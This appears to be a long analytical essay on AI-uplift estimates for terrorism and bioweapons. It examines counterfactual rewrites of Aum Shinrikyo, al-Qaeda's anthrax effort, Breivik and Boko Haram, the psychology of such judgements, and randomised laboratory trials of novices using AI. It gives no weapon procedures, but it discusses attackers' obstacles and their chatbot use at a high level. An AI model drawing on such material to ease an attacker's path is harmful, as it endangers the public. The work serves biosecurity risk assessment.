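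The specialist they found was Ahmed, who wrote from Europe that he had failed to obtain a harmful strain and needed more money. Al-Zawahiri, unhappy with his results and attitude, dropped him in 2000. Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, then took over the work in Kandahar, and the American-led invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory there.

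Sandbrink writes about teaching Ahmed, but the obstacles he reported were a lack of material and a lack of money, and learning more about anthrax would not have given him either. A defender of Sandbrink could point out that al-Qaeda's leaders thought they needed an expert, and that a chatbot is now the nearest thing to one that most people can consult, but that would be a claim about replacing Ahmed.

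Ahmed also seems to have known more than Sandbrink's sentence implies. Milton Leitenberg, who reviewed the seized documents, is quoted in the news report *U.S. stymied in al-Qaeda anthrax case* as saying that Ahmed "at least understood the professional procedures and methods". Leitenberg said Ahmed might, in theory, have succeeded if he had kept trying in the laboratory. This gives Sandbrink a better argument than the one he makes, since help with troubleshooting might reduce the number of attempts a person needs. However, according to the report, nobody has made public exactly how far al-Qaeda got with Ahmed's help.

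Harmouch (2026) gives a rival account of what stopped the programme. She says in the *Washington Quarterly* that Ahmed and Sufaat did obtain anthrax strains and that only the invasion disrupted their efforts. She does not make clear whether the strains were harmful. The WMD Commission, an official American review, agreed with intelligence agencies in *Al-Qa'ida in Afghanistan* (2005) that al-Qaeda had only a limited ability to cause mass casualties with such weapons. According to Pita and Gunaratna, the Commission also found that the biological programme was further ahead than the agencies had first estimated.

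If Harmouch is right, al-Qaeda ran out of time, and AI might have helped by speeding up the work. That claim requires estimates of how long the group still needed and how much time AI would have saved, and Sandbrink gives neither. If Pita and Gunaratna are right, the group lacked something more basic than time. On both accounts, a lack of information was at most a contributing cause of the failure.

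Rewrites of failed attacks begin with a group that has already decided to attempt one, so they can't show whether AI would lead more groups to try. Al-Zawahiri wrote in his messages that his group became aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning that they were easy to make. Sandbrink similarly suggests that if AI makes such weapons look more achievable, more groups may try to make them, and one of them may succeed. AI could therefore increase the danger even if it would not have changed the outcome for any group in the historical record.

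### Arguing from Breivik's success

Brent and McKelvey start with a success, so they don't have to diagnose a failure. Their example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian bomb-maker, who had no real scientific training.

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, summarises the chapter on Breivik. He learned mostly from the internet and kept notes that served as both a laboratory record and a manual for others. The notes show that he had to choose between alternatives, work around practical constraints and deal with unexpected problems, as well as follow instructions. People usually say a novice can learn these things only from an experienced colleague.

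Brent and McKelvey conclude that a language model could put much of this skill into words. They extend the conclusion to biology partly because others have already documented the steps for producing some viruses, and partly because, they argue, Breivik's operations were easily more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses. They reason that if Breivik could master those operations from written sources without training, a motivated person with an AI system should be able to master the laboratory work.

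Breivik's case is a strong argument against the view that such work is impossible without formal training. One exception is enough to refute that view, even if Brent and McKelvey chose the example because it succeeded. In an earlier version of the paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), they write that safety assessments "mistakenly assume" that developing biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. If an assessment does treat practical skill as an absolute barrier to every technical project, Breivik is a good counterexample.

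Breivik's case is much weaker evidence of how often a lack of skill stops people. It would look the same whether he was the one success among two similar people who tried, a rate of 50%, or among 500, a rate of 0.2%. To estimate how strong the barrier is, we would need to know about people with similar motives, time and money who tried and failed, but such people rarely become famous or have their notes studied.

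The inference from chemistry to biology is also doubtful. Brent and McKelvey compare how complex the operations are, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main point about biology is that living things are unpredictable. A short procedure can still be hard to learn if it gives different results in different places. Aum Shinrikyo succeeded with chemical weapons and failed with biological ones, which is a reason not to treat skill in one field as evidence of skill in the other.

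Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives a counterexample in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. When Soviet planners moved production of an anthrax weapon to a plant in Kazakhstan, the staff there received extensive written protocols and samples. They still needed five years, and could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after scientists from the original institute came to work with them. The argument is that if trained staff with official documents struggled that much, an amateur with a chatbot would have little hope.

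But she chose her example too, and the Soviet plant was trying to mass-produce a military weapon. Hymans's distinction suggests that a small group might settle for something far less demanding. The Soviet case and Breivik's differ in field, scale and standard of success, so neither shows how an untrained person would do at small-scale biological work.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. For Brent and McKelvey, knowledge stops being tacit once someone can put it into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge can be put into words, but says that analysts who stop there define the term too narrowly, because they leave out unconscious skills and knowledge that only a team possesses. She also argues that users without a background in the subject can't tell when an AI system has given them bad advice. Breivik's case is partial evidence against her, since he worked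 alone and learned to correct his own mistakes, but his project may not have needed the kinds of knowledge she has in mind.

Breivik succeeded without a language model, so a model could have saved him time but could not have turned a failure into a success. AI might make that difference for people who would have given up where he carried on, but his case contains no information about them.

### Comparing one attack with another

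Writers who start with a different successful attacker can draw quite different lessons. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. The paper attributes the attack to someone with specialised knowledge and access to highly sophisticated laboratory equipment, then raises the concern that AI-driven biotechnology could let people with less knowledge and fewer resources do something similar.

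This rewrite replaces the attacker's expertise and equipment with AI. Unlike Breivik, who was an amateur, this attacker was an expert with a good laboratory. The case shows what such a person could do, but not whether AI can substitute for the expertise and the laboratory, which is what the writer needs to establish.

In *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies compares more and less successful attackers, which the argument about Breivik does not do. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which he says killed 5 people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He also compares the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14, with the Islamic State's attacks in Paris, which killed 130. Brobst attributes these differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, and argues that AI can help with all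 three.

Some of this is plausible, but comparing two pairs of attacks can't isolate the effect of knowledge from everything else that differed. The Paris attackers had a large organisation behind them. Brobst writes that "superior access to information" made the Oklahoma City bombing deadlier, yet he also says the bombers drew on military training. The dates also weaken his argument. The Oklahoma City bombing took place in 1995, when few people used the internet, and the Boston bombing in 2013, when nearly everyone in America could use it. If access to information had been the main difference, the later attackers should have had the advantage.

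Brobst could answer that AI mainly helps people find and understand information that is already available. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but these pairs don't test it. He also picked pairs with a large gap in deaths. A fairer comparison would include attackers who had good information and still killed few people.

### Taking AI out of an attack

For attacks since 2025 in which the attacker used a chatbot, the analyst can do the reverse and imagine the attack without AI. This changes far fewer facts than adding AI to the 1990s, because the attacker, the police, the shops and the rest of the internet can all stay as they were. It is also easy to imagine how the change could have happened, since the attacker might have preferred a search engine or the AI company might have closed his account. This comes close to what Lebow calls a plausible world. There is also less room to argue about which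 AI is meant, because the attacker used a specific product.

But nobody saw how the same person would have done without the chatbot, and three cases show how much this matters.

In January 2025, a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. According to Brobst, law enforcement described it as the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. That description doesn't show that he depended on the chatbot or that the attack would have been less harmful without it.

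In May 2025, a 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. According to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), a report by the German broadcaster DW, he had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. The manifesto might have been shorter or worse without ChatGPT, but the report gives no reason to think that the stabbing depended on the chatbot.

The bombing in Delhi in November 2025 is a better candidate, because investigators link AI to the weapon itself. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a charge sheet that India's National Investigation Agency filed in May 2026. Investigators reportedly wrote that the main accused learned from both YouTube and ChatGPT. Removing ChatGPT would change nothing if the videos alone were enough, but it could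 matter a great deal if the accused needed the chatbot to make sense of them. The brief doesn't establish which was the case, and no court has yet tested the charge sheet's accusations.

### What former Boko Haram members report

The most detailed evidence comes from Antonia Juelich, the Cambridge researcher whose Boko Haram interviews Bergen cites. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* says that she conducted 57 interviews, all face to face. Former members told her that both main factions had specialist units that used AI and passed advice to commanders. They repeatedly described practical gains, including more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. One told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

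The interviewees saw how the group operated before and after it adopted AI, so they can compare the two periods, which nobody can do for Aum Shinrikyo. Some of the gains they describe could well be real and important, but the interviews are much less useful for measuring their size.

HSToday says that the study does not measure exactly how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* quotes a bolder claim from Juelich's report, that several improvements together enabled complex operations "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". This counterfactual is consistent with HSToday's account only if the group could have made at least some of the improvements without AI. Otherwise, it would seem to follow that the operations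 were impossible without AI.

Operatives linked to the Islamic State trained selected commanders to use AI and provided laptops and continuing support. Juelich suggests that this knowledge spread through the same channels that have long spread weapons skills and battlefield tactics. An analyst estimating what AI added therefore has to decide whether to remove only the AI or the trainers as well. If the trainers are removed too, the estimate includes their contribution. If they stay, they might have taught the same commanders something else useful. A before-and-after comparison also includes whatever else the group learned from experience over those years.

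Witnesses also might not know how much of any good advice they received came from the AI and how much from the people running it, because ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves and had to send questions up to commanders or the AI units. ASIS International also notes that the use Juelich describes dates mainly from 2024, and that she calls Boko Haram one of the most adaptable groups of its kind. Her findings are therefore weak evidence about today's models, and a less adaptable group might have gained less from the same tools.

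### What still prevents a verdict

In all these cases, the hardest thing to establish is what the attacker would have used instead of AI. Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, told DW that a would-be terrorist can fairly easily find such information elsewhere on the internet, and that AI alone is unlikely to make an attack succeed. Adam Hadley, who directs the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism, agreed that a determined person will eventually find most information. But he thinks AI changes "speed, ease and comprehensiveness", and compares a chatbot to a coach and a search engine to a manual.

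Both could be right about different people. A determined attacker might have managed without the chatbot a few weeks later, while someone less determined might have given up. Even a delay can change the outcome if it gives the police time to act. Judging whether AI mattered in one attack therefore depends at least as much on the attacker's persistence as on what the chatbot could do. According to the CSIS brief, AI will probably make low-level attackers modestly more competent, because it can organise information but can't remove stress, inexperience or poor logistics.

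Chat records would help answer this, but outsiders rarely see all of them. DW reports that security agencies often don't release details of how attackers used AI. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that the evidence is scattered among AI companies, intelligence agencies and independent researchers. A company sees what happens on its own accounts but not the attacker's web searches, conversations or failed experiments. Members of Boko Haram used several companies' models, so no single company would have had a complete record of even their AI use.

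Even a complete log would show only what the attacker did with the chatbot. If he asked a question, received an answer and acted on it, the log couldn't show whether he already partly knew the answer or would soon have found it elsewhere. It might instead show that the chatbot misled him and that he would have done better without it.

Reported cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Police search the devices of people who carry out or nearly carry out attacks, and journalists are more likely to report the search if it turns up chatbot use. Someone who asked a chatbot for help, got nowhere and lost interest may never be noticed, and attacks carried out without AI don't appear in news coverage about AI. Reported cases can therefore make chatbots look more effective than they are, although secrecy may hide cases in which they helped a great deal.

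Counting more such attacks will not show whether AI gives attackers an advantage. Dass expects many more attacks that involve AI in some way, but that would happen even if AI didn't help attackers, because more people use chatbots for everything. To find out whether it helps, researchers would have to compare attackers who used AI with similar people who relied on other sources, including those in both groups who failed or gave up.

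## Why do rewritten incidents persuade more than they should?

The records rarely show what AI would have changed, so readers tend to judge a rewrite by how plausible it sounds. Psychologists have found this unreliable, because people, including specialists, misjudge the likelihood of stories and past events in ways that experiments can reproduce. Some of these errors make alarming rewrites too convincing, and others do the same for sceptical ones.

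### Why detail makes a story convincing

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes a questionnaire that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave in July 1982 to 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and this suspension of relations. The two events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because relations could also be suspended without an invasion. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

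Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives a reason for the break, and people find an event easier to believe when they can see how it might happen. But adding a step can never make a story more likely, because each step multiplies the story's probability by a number no greater than 1, as in Lebow's criterion for long stories.

Suppose that 50 of every 100 people in the man's position would mend the washing machine if they had a chatbot, 30 of them because the chatbot suggested the filter and 20 in some other way. The man then has a 50% chance of mending the machine, but only a 30% chance of mending it because the chatbot suggested the filter. The longer account is less probable, but it may well sound more convincing because it explains how he did it.

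A story in which one missing fact explains a failed attack can seem more probable than it is. Many readers would doubt that Aum Shinrikyo would have succeeded with a chatbot, but find it more believable that the chatbot would have corrected a scientist's misunderstanding and that the cult would then have succeeded. The second claim can't be more probable than the first, because it describes only one of the ways the first could be true.

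The same rule limits what a sceptic can conclude from refuting a rewrite. If Endo would never have asked the chatbot the right question, that rules out only one route to success.

Detail can also be a good reason to change one's mind. A reader who had no idea how a chatbot might help in a laboratory may reasonably find the general claim more likely after seeing a specific example. The mistake is to think the example more likely than the general claim.

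### Knowing how the story ended

Readers of a rewrite know that the real attack failed. Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of knowing an outcome in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). His participants read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened.

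People who read only the passage about the war gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those also told that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21% among people who read only the passage and 38% among those also told that the Gurkhas had won. Everyone read the same account of the war, so the differences came from the added sentence stating the outcome.

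Fischhoff also asked how relevant each fact in the passage was, and people rated facts as more relevant when they fitted the outcome they had read. In a further experiment, he asked participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still gave it too high a probability, an effect psychologists now call hindsight bias.

Readers who know that a weapons programme failed may see a gap in a scientist's knowledge as the reason, without asking how many successful projects had similar gaps. Danzig and colleagues found that Aum Shinrikyo had serious failures alongside its successes, so a serious mistake did not always stop the cult.

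Hindsight also makes the rewrite seem stronger. When the gap appears to have made failure certain, readers tend to infer that closing it would have made success likely. But if the failure had several causes, each enough on its own, closing the gap would not have prevented it. A reader who has settled on one cause is unlikely to look for the others.

Tests of chatbots can have the same problem. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain the point that Endo supposedly missed already knows from the history which point to ask about. Endo did not know this, so a good answer is only weak evidence that the chatbot would have helped him.

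Hindsight also favours the sceptic, because it makes the failure of a group as eccentric as Aum Shinrikyo look inevitable, even though the group did make sarin.

### When the parts add up to more than the whole

Tetlock and Lebow, who had each proposed rules for judging counterfactuals, also tested how specialists judge them. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), they asked experts on world politics to work backward through the Cuban missile crisis day by day, from its peaceful end on 29 October 1962 to its beginning on 16 October.

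The experts estimated how probable a peaceful ending had been on each day, which shows when they thought peace became inevitable. They also estimated how probable the more violent endings combined had been, which shows when they thought war became impossible. The crisis had to end one way or the other, so the two estimates for each day should add up to 100%, and peace should have become inevitable when war became impossible.

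The experts' estimates for peace and for all the more violent endings tended to add up to slightly more than 100%. Tetlock and Lebow then had some of the experts divide the violent endings by whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean or spread, whether it killed fewer or more than 100 people, and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The experts gave each specific ending its own probability. These probabilities added up to much more than the single estimate for all the more violent endings, and the total including peace rose well above 100%. Historians who considered alternatives to the rise of the West showed a similar pattern.

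Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this effect in *Support Theory* (1994) by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. A general description such as "war" brings only a few possibilities to mind. A specific description makes people think of evidence they would otherwise have overlooked, so the specific possibilities together seem more probable than the general one that contains them.

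In one of their experiments, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%. Other students estimated the parts separately, giving 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%. The true figure was about 92%, so breaking the category down brought the students closer to the truth. Breaking down unnatural causes made the estimates worse. The single estimate was 32% and the parts added up to 53%, when the true figure was about 8%. So when the parts add up to more than the single estimate, at least one estimate is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which to correct.

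Listing the ways AI might have helped in a past attack can produce the same effect. A reader who considers information, troubleshooting, planning and logistics separately may give each a fair chance of having saved the attack. Together, these chances may leave too little probability that the group would have failed anyway. A sceptic who lists every obstacle the group faced produces the same error in reverse, because each obstacle seems to make failure more likely even when several of them overlap.

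People also greatly underestimate causes that are left off a list. Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in *Fault Trees* (1978), using diagrams of the reasons a car might not start. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Others saw a version without three of the main branches, including the ignition system. They should have put about 47% under "all other problems" to account for the missing branches, but they put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow properly for what was missing.

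A rewrite that explains a failure by a single missing fact is like a diagram with most of its branches removed. Writers have suggested at least seven causes for the failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme. If a reader hears of only one, the other six fall under "other reasons", and Fischhoff's results suggest that the reader will give those far too little weight. Briefly mentioning that there were other factors doesn't help much, since the people in his experiment also had a category for them.

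Tetlock and Lebow measured each expert's need for closure, the psychological term for wanting firm, simple explanations. They found that breaking the alternatives down had more effect on experts with a low need for closure, who were more comfortable with complexity and exceptions. These experts could imagine more ways for history to have gone, and so gave too much probability to too many of them. Experts who preferred simple explanations resisted this effect, but they also resisted evidence of chance that didn't fit their theories. Open-mindedness therefore doesn't protect readers against a detailed rewrite, and may make them more vulnerable to it.

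### Near misses that suit the reader

A close-call counterfactual is a claim that history nearly turned out differently. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Tetlock found that experts tended to reject such a claim if it threatened their understanding of the past. For example, someone who believes that nuclear deterrence reliably keeps the peace has a reason to deny that the superpowers nearly went to war over Cuba.

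The same kind of expert was much more receptive to a near miss when it excused a failed prediction. Someone who had predicted that Soviet hardliners would hold on to power could point out that the coup of August 1991 had almost succeeded. Tetlock's subtitle summarises the two tendencies as "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". Both were stronger among experts with a high need for closure.

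He found similar habits in a much larger project, which collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), which he wrote with three colleagues, lists "self-serving biases in counterfactual reasoning" among the project's findings, along with overconfidence and hindsight bias.

Accepting one near miss and rejecting another can be reasonable. Some events came closer to happening than others, and a well-supported theory is a legitimate reason to doubt a claim that conflicts with it. It becomes a double standard when people demand much stronger evidence for the near misses they dislike.

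Writers on past attacks have many chances to favour evidence that suits their views. Someone already worried about AI may accept that Aum Shinrikyo nearly produced a working biological weapon, because the cult had money, scientists and years to keep trying. A sceptic may reply that it never came close, because its leaders were impatient and ignored their own results. Danzig and colleagues documented the cult's persistence, and Bleek documented its leaders' impatience. A reader who remembers only one of these findings probably chose it because it fit what they already believed about AI.

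Readers face a similar choice in the al-Qaeda case. Harmouch describes a close call, in which only the invasion of Afghanistan stopped the anthrax programme. That account supports the view that a little more speed would have been dangerous. Readers who doubt that AI matters will prefer the account by Pita and Gunaratna, in which the group's specialist failed to get a harmful strain. A careful reader should be able to say what evidence would change their mind about which account to accept, and should hold evidence for either account to the same standard.

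People on both sides of the debate about AI can claim that their predictions were almost right. If years pass without a major attack, someone who predicted one can say that a disrupted plot would have succeeded with slightly better luck. If an attack happens, someone who predicted that AI would make no difference can say that the attacker would have managed without it. Either defence may be true in a particular case, but if someone can always use one, events can't test their prediction.

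### Predicting what the archives will show

Forecasters have an advantage over people who write counterfactuals, because events eventually show whether they were right. Researchers often use the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. For a claim about what Aum Shinrikyo would have done with a chatbot, no value of o exists, so nobody can work out the score.

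But many questions about the past do have answers that have not come to light yet. In *Predicting the Past*, published in the *American Historical Review*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) ask historians to predict what unseen evidence will show, which they call making a retrodiction. Historians already do this without saying so. For example, at least one historian had concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States effectively stopped mattering in 1940, but archival research later showed that they had remained a source of tension for decades.

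Gill and colleagues suggest that historians end an article with specific predictions about records that are still closed, and say how confident they are in each. Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth did something like this in 2000, when they listed what they expected Soviet documents not yet released to show about the end of the Cold War. Historians can know roughly when such predictions will be tested. Britain's National Archives, for example, holds back many government documents for twenty years.

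Historians could also preregister their predictions. After their usual background research, but before visiting the most important archive or interviewing the main witnesses, they would publish what they expected to find and why. This would make it difficult to claim afterwards that they had known all along, as hindsight bias encourages people to do. Others could check predictions hidden in older books against newly opened files, although vague predictions are easy to defend after the fact.

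The most ambitious proposal is a retrodiction tournament. The organisers would collect recently released documents that the participants had not seen, give participants some background, and ask them to infer what the documents contain. With enough questions and participants, the organisers could learn which kinds of people and methods do best. In forecasting tournaments, experts who relied on one big idea did no better than random guessing, while those who drew on many ideas showed modest foresight. Gill and colleagues say that nobody knows yet whether this also holds for judgements about the past.

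Historians would not necessarily do well. When social scientists predicted how the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic would affect things like depression and prejudice, they were no more accurate than a sample of ordinary Americans.

Retrodiction would be useful for the histories behind rewrites, because many of the disputes are about facts, such as whether Aum Shinrikyo's members knew that their anthrax strain was harmless, or whether Endo misunderstood the point that Sandbrink mentions. People who disagree could publish their probabilities before anyone conducts another interview or opens another file. Gill and colleagues recommend that rivals agree beforehand on what would count as evidence, so that neither can dismiss it later. For a secret programme, though, the evidence may never appear.

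Retrodiction can refute a rewritten incident by showing that its history is wrong, but even a perfect record of successful retrodictions would not establish what AI would have done. Gill and colleagues distinguish counterfactual reasoning, which deals with hypothetical histories, from retrodiction, which tries to predict "the factual past". If a newly found notebook proved that Endo had misunderstood the point, Sandbrink's diagnosis would be much stronger, but the notebook could not show what Endo or the cult would have done with a chatbot. If the notebook showed that Endo had understood the point all along, the rewrite would lose its basis.

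### Scoring "what if" in simulated worlds

To score the counterfactual itself, researchers need a world they can run twice. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, set up a programme to do this with simulations. This matters to the agencies because, after a failure, they ask what would have prevented it and turn the answer into advice. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, little research had measured whether such answers were accurate, so there was little evidence that the lessons were usually right.

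The simulations included a pandemic model and the computer game Civilization V, as Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* explains. Participants could study one run and predict what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. The researchers knew the answer because they could rerun the simulation with that change. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team that included some of their best forecasters, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

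IARPA's summary describes the FOCUS programme as a success, saying it helped analysts to "correctly answer" how history would have been different if someone had acted otherwise. But the summary gives no figures, so readers can't tell how often the analysts were right, or how much better they did than people without the training.

*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes an IARPA-funded study that was probably part of the same programme. The study put people into teams of three and trained them on one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego. Each team spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 questions about three counterfactual scenarios. The members examined the background and what had happened, drew up a causal model with at least five factors, and made a forecast, which they revised after discussing their disagreements.

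Widmer and colleagues compared ways of combining the members' answers. The best method included each person's earlier forecast as well as the final one, which improved the error score by 0.0066 compared with a simple average. Giving more weight to people who had been more accurate about the factual outcome made the error slightly worse, by 0.0019.

If larger studies confirmed that result, it would be a reason not to treat the winner of a retrodiction tournament as an authority on counterfactuals. Knowing what happened and knowing what would have happened may be partly different skills. The evidence is thin for now, because the differences are tiny, Widmer and colleagues report no significance tests, and their figures compare ways of combining answers without showing how accurate the teams were overall.

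AI models can take similar tests. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Lee, Merrill and Karger copy a saved game, make one change, such as giving a country a new form of government or 500 extra gold, and let the altered game continue. They then score the models' forecasts against what happens. They describe this part of their work as a demonstration and not a full test of causal judgement.

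They also point out that a single run may have an unusual outcome. They propose running the same starting position many times with different random events and scoring a forecast against how often each outcome occurs. This would suit counterfactual claims better than a single rerun, because a claim like "The group would probably have succeeded" is about a probability, and one imagined success or failure would not prove or disprove it.

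Their results for ordinary forecasts, in which the game was not changed, give some support to Levy's preference for short causal chains. The models' average error on numerical questions grew almost fivefold as the forecasts extended from 30 turns ahead to 210. A rewrite that starts with a scientist's question and ends with a death toll also covers a long chain of events.

A simulated world has fixed rules that a careful player can learn, and Freeciv's opponents also follow programmed rules. Nobody has such rules for a secretive cult and the police looking for it. A good score in a simulation would be some reason to take a person's judgement about Aum Shinrikyo more seriously than other people's, but it would not show that the judgement was right.

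### What imagining alternatives corrects

Imagining how the past might have gone is still useful, because although it exaggerates the probability of alternatives, it also reduces hindsight bias. Slovic and Fischhoff tested this in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (1977). People who learned how a scientific experiment had turned out were too confident that it would turn out the same way again. When they also had to consider how the opposite result might have come about, their overconfidence shrank but didn't disappear.

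People who know the past well need this remedy too. Gill and colleagues quote Aroop Mukharji and Richard Zeckhauser, who argue that everyone, including professional historians, underplays uncertainty to some degree when explaining what happened. The same tendency can make a failed attack look harmless in retrospect. Insurers imagine worse versions of past disasters partly because luck may be a large part of why a loss was small.

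Tetlock and Lebow's experiments suggest that relying on theory and picturing alternatives in detail each correct one mistake and encourage another. Experts who relied on theory were too quick to see what happened as inevitable, while those who pictured the alternatives gave them so much probability that the total exceeded 100%. Estimators can guard against the second mistake by making the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 100%, including the outcome in which the group has AI and still fails. This won't reveal the right numbers, but anyone who raises the probability of one vivid success then has to say which other outcome is less likely.

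Imagining alternatives gives good reason to doubt that Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme was bound to fail. It suggests that the outcome depended on chance and on the choices of the people involved. It doesn't show that AI would have changed the outcome, because many things unrelated to AI could also have changed it.

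## Do controlled trials bear out what the rewrites assume?

In a randomised trial, researchers assign volunteers by chance to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone, then compare how well the two groups do. The groups should be similar on average in ability, patience and prior knowledge, so if the AI group does clearly better, AI is the most likely reason. The internet-only group shows roughly how the AI group would have done without AI. Anyone who rewrites a past incident, such as Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, has to imagine one side of this comparison because nobody can rerun the incident.

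A trial can test whether access to AI improves performance on a set task for people like the volunteers, which is only part of the question behind a rewrite. A trial of washing-machine repairs might show that a chatbot raises the success rate from 40% to 50%, but it could not show why one man gave up on a particular Saturday or whether he would have asked the chatbot anything. Similarly, a laboratory trial can test whether a chatbot makes up for a lack of expertise, but not whether a lack of expertise stopped Aum Shinrikyo or whether Asahara would have accepted better advice.

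### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices doing laboratory work, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The team, led by the non-profit Active Site, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks in an equipped laboratory for four hours each weekday over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked.

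The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without the separate filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the results. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

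The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and a production task. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

with a 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, from 0.24 to 2.62. In other words, AI might have cut the success rate to a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. Nine successes are too few to narrow it down. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

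The result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, but better evidence against a very large effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly reports signs of modest help and "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

Those signs come from smaller parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant, but excluding people means the comparison is no longer fully randomized. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

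Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of some benefit. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome, but it uses far more of the data.

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had already run a much smaller pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). They gave ten employees without laboratory experience a routine, harmless task lasting about three days. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the internet group completed the task. If AI made no difference,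 the AI group would still have at least three of the four successes about 26% of the time by chance.

The second attempts are harder to interpret. After them, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that three of the five people in the internet group had also succeeded, but their account of the individual attempts shows two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck. The pilot's results are compatible with a large benefit from AI, a small one or none.

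Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should record in detail how people use AI instead of aiming for statistical significance, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation. Such detail is useful, and Active Site's step-by-step records showed progress that the main outcome missed. But variation between people is also a good reason to recruit more of them, because in a group of five, one unusually capable person can produce the whole difference.

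### Novices at a computer

AI helped far more in a study that involved no laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each worked either with AI or without it throughout. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

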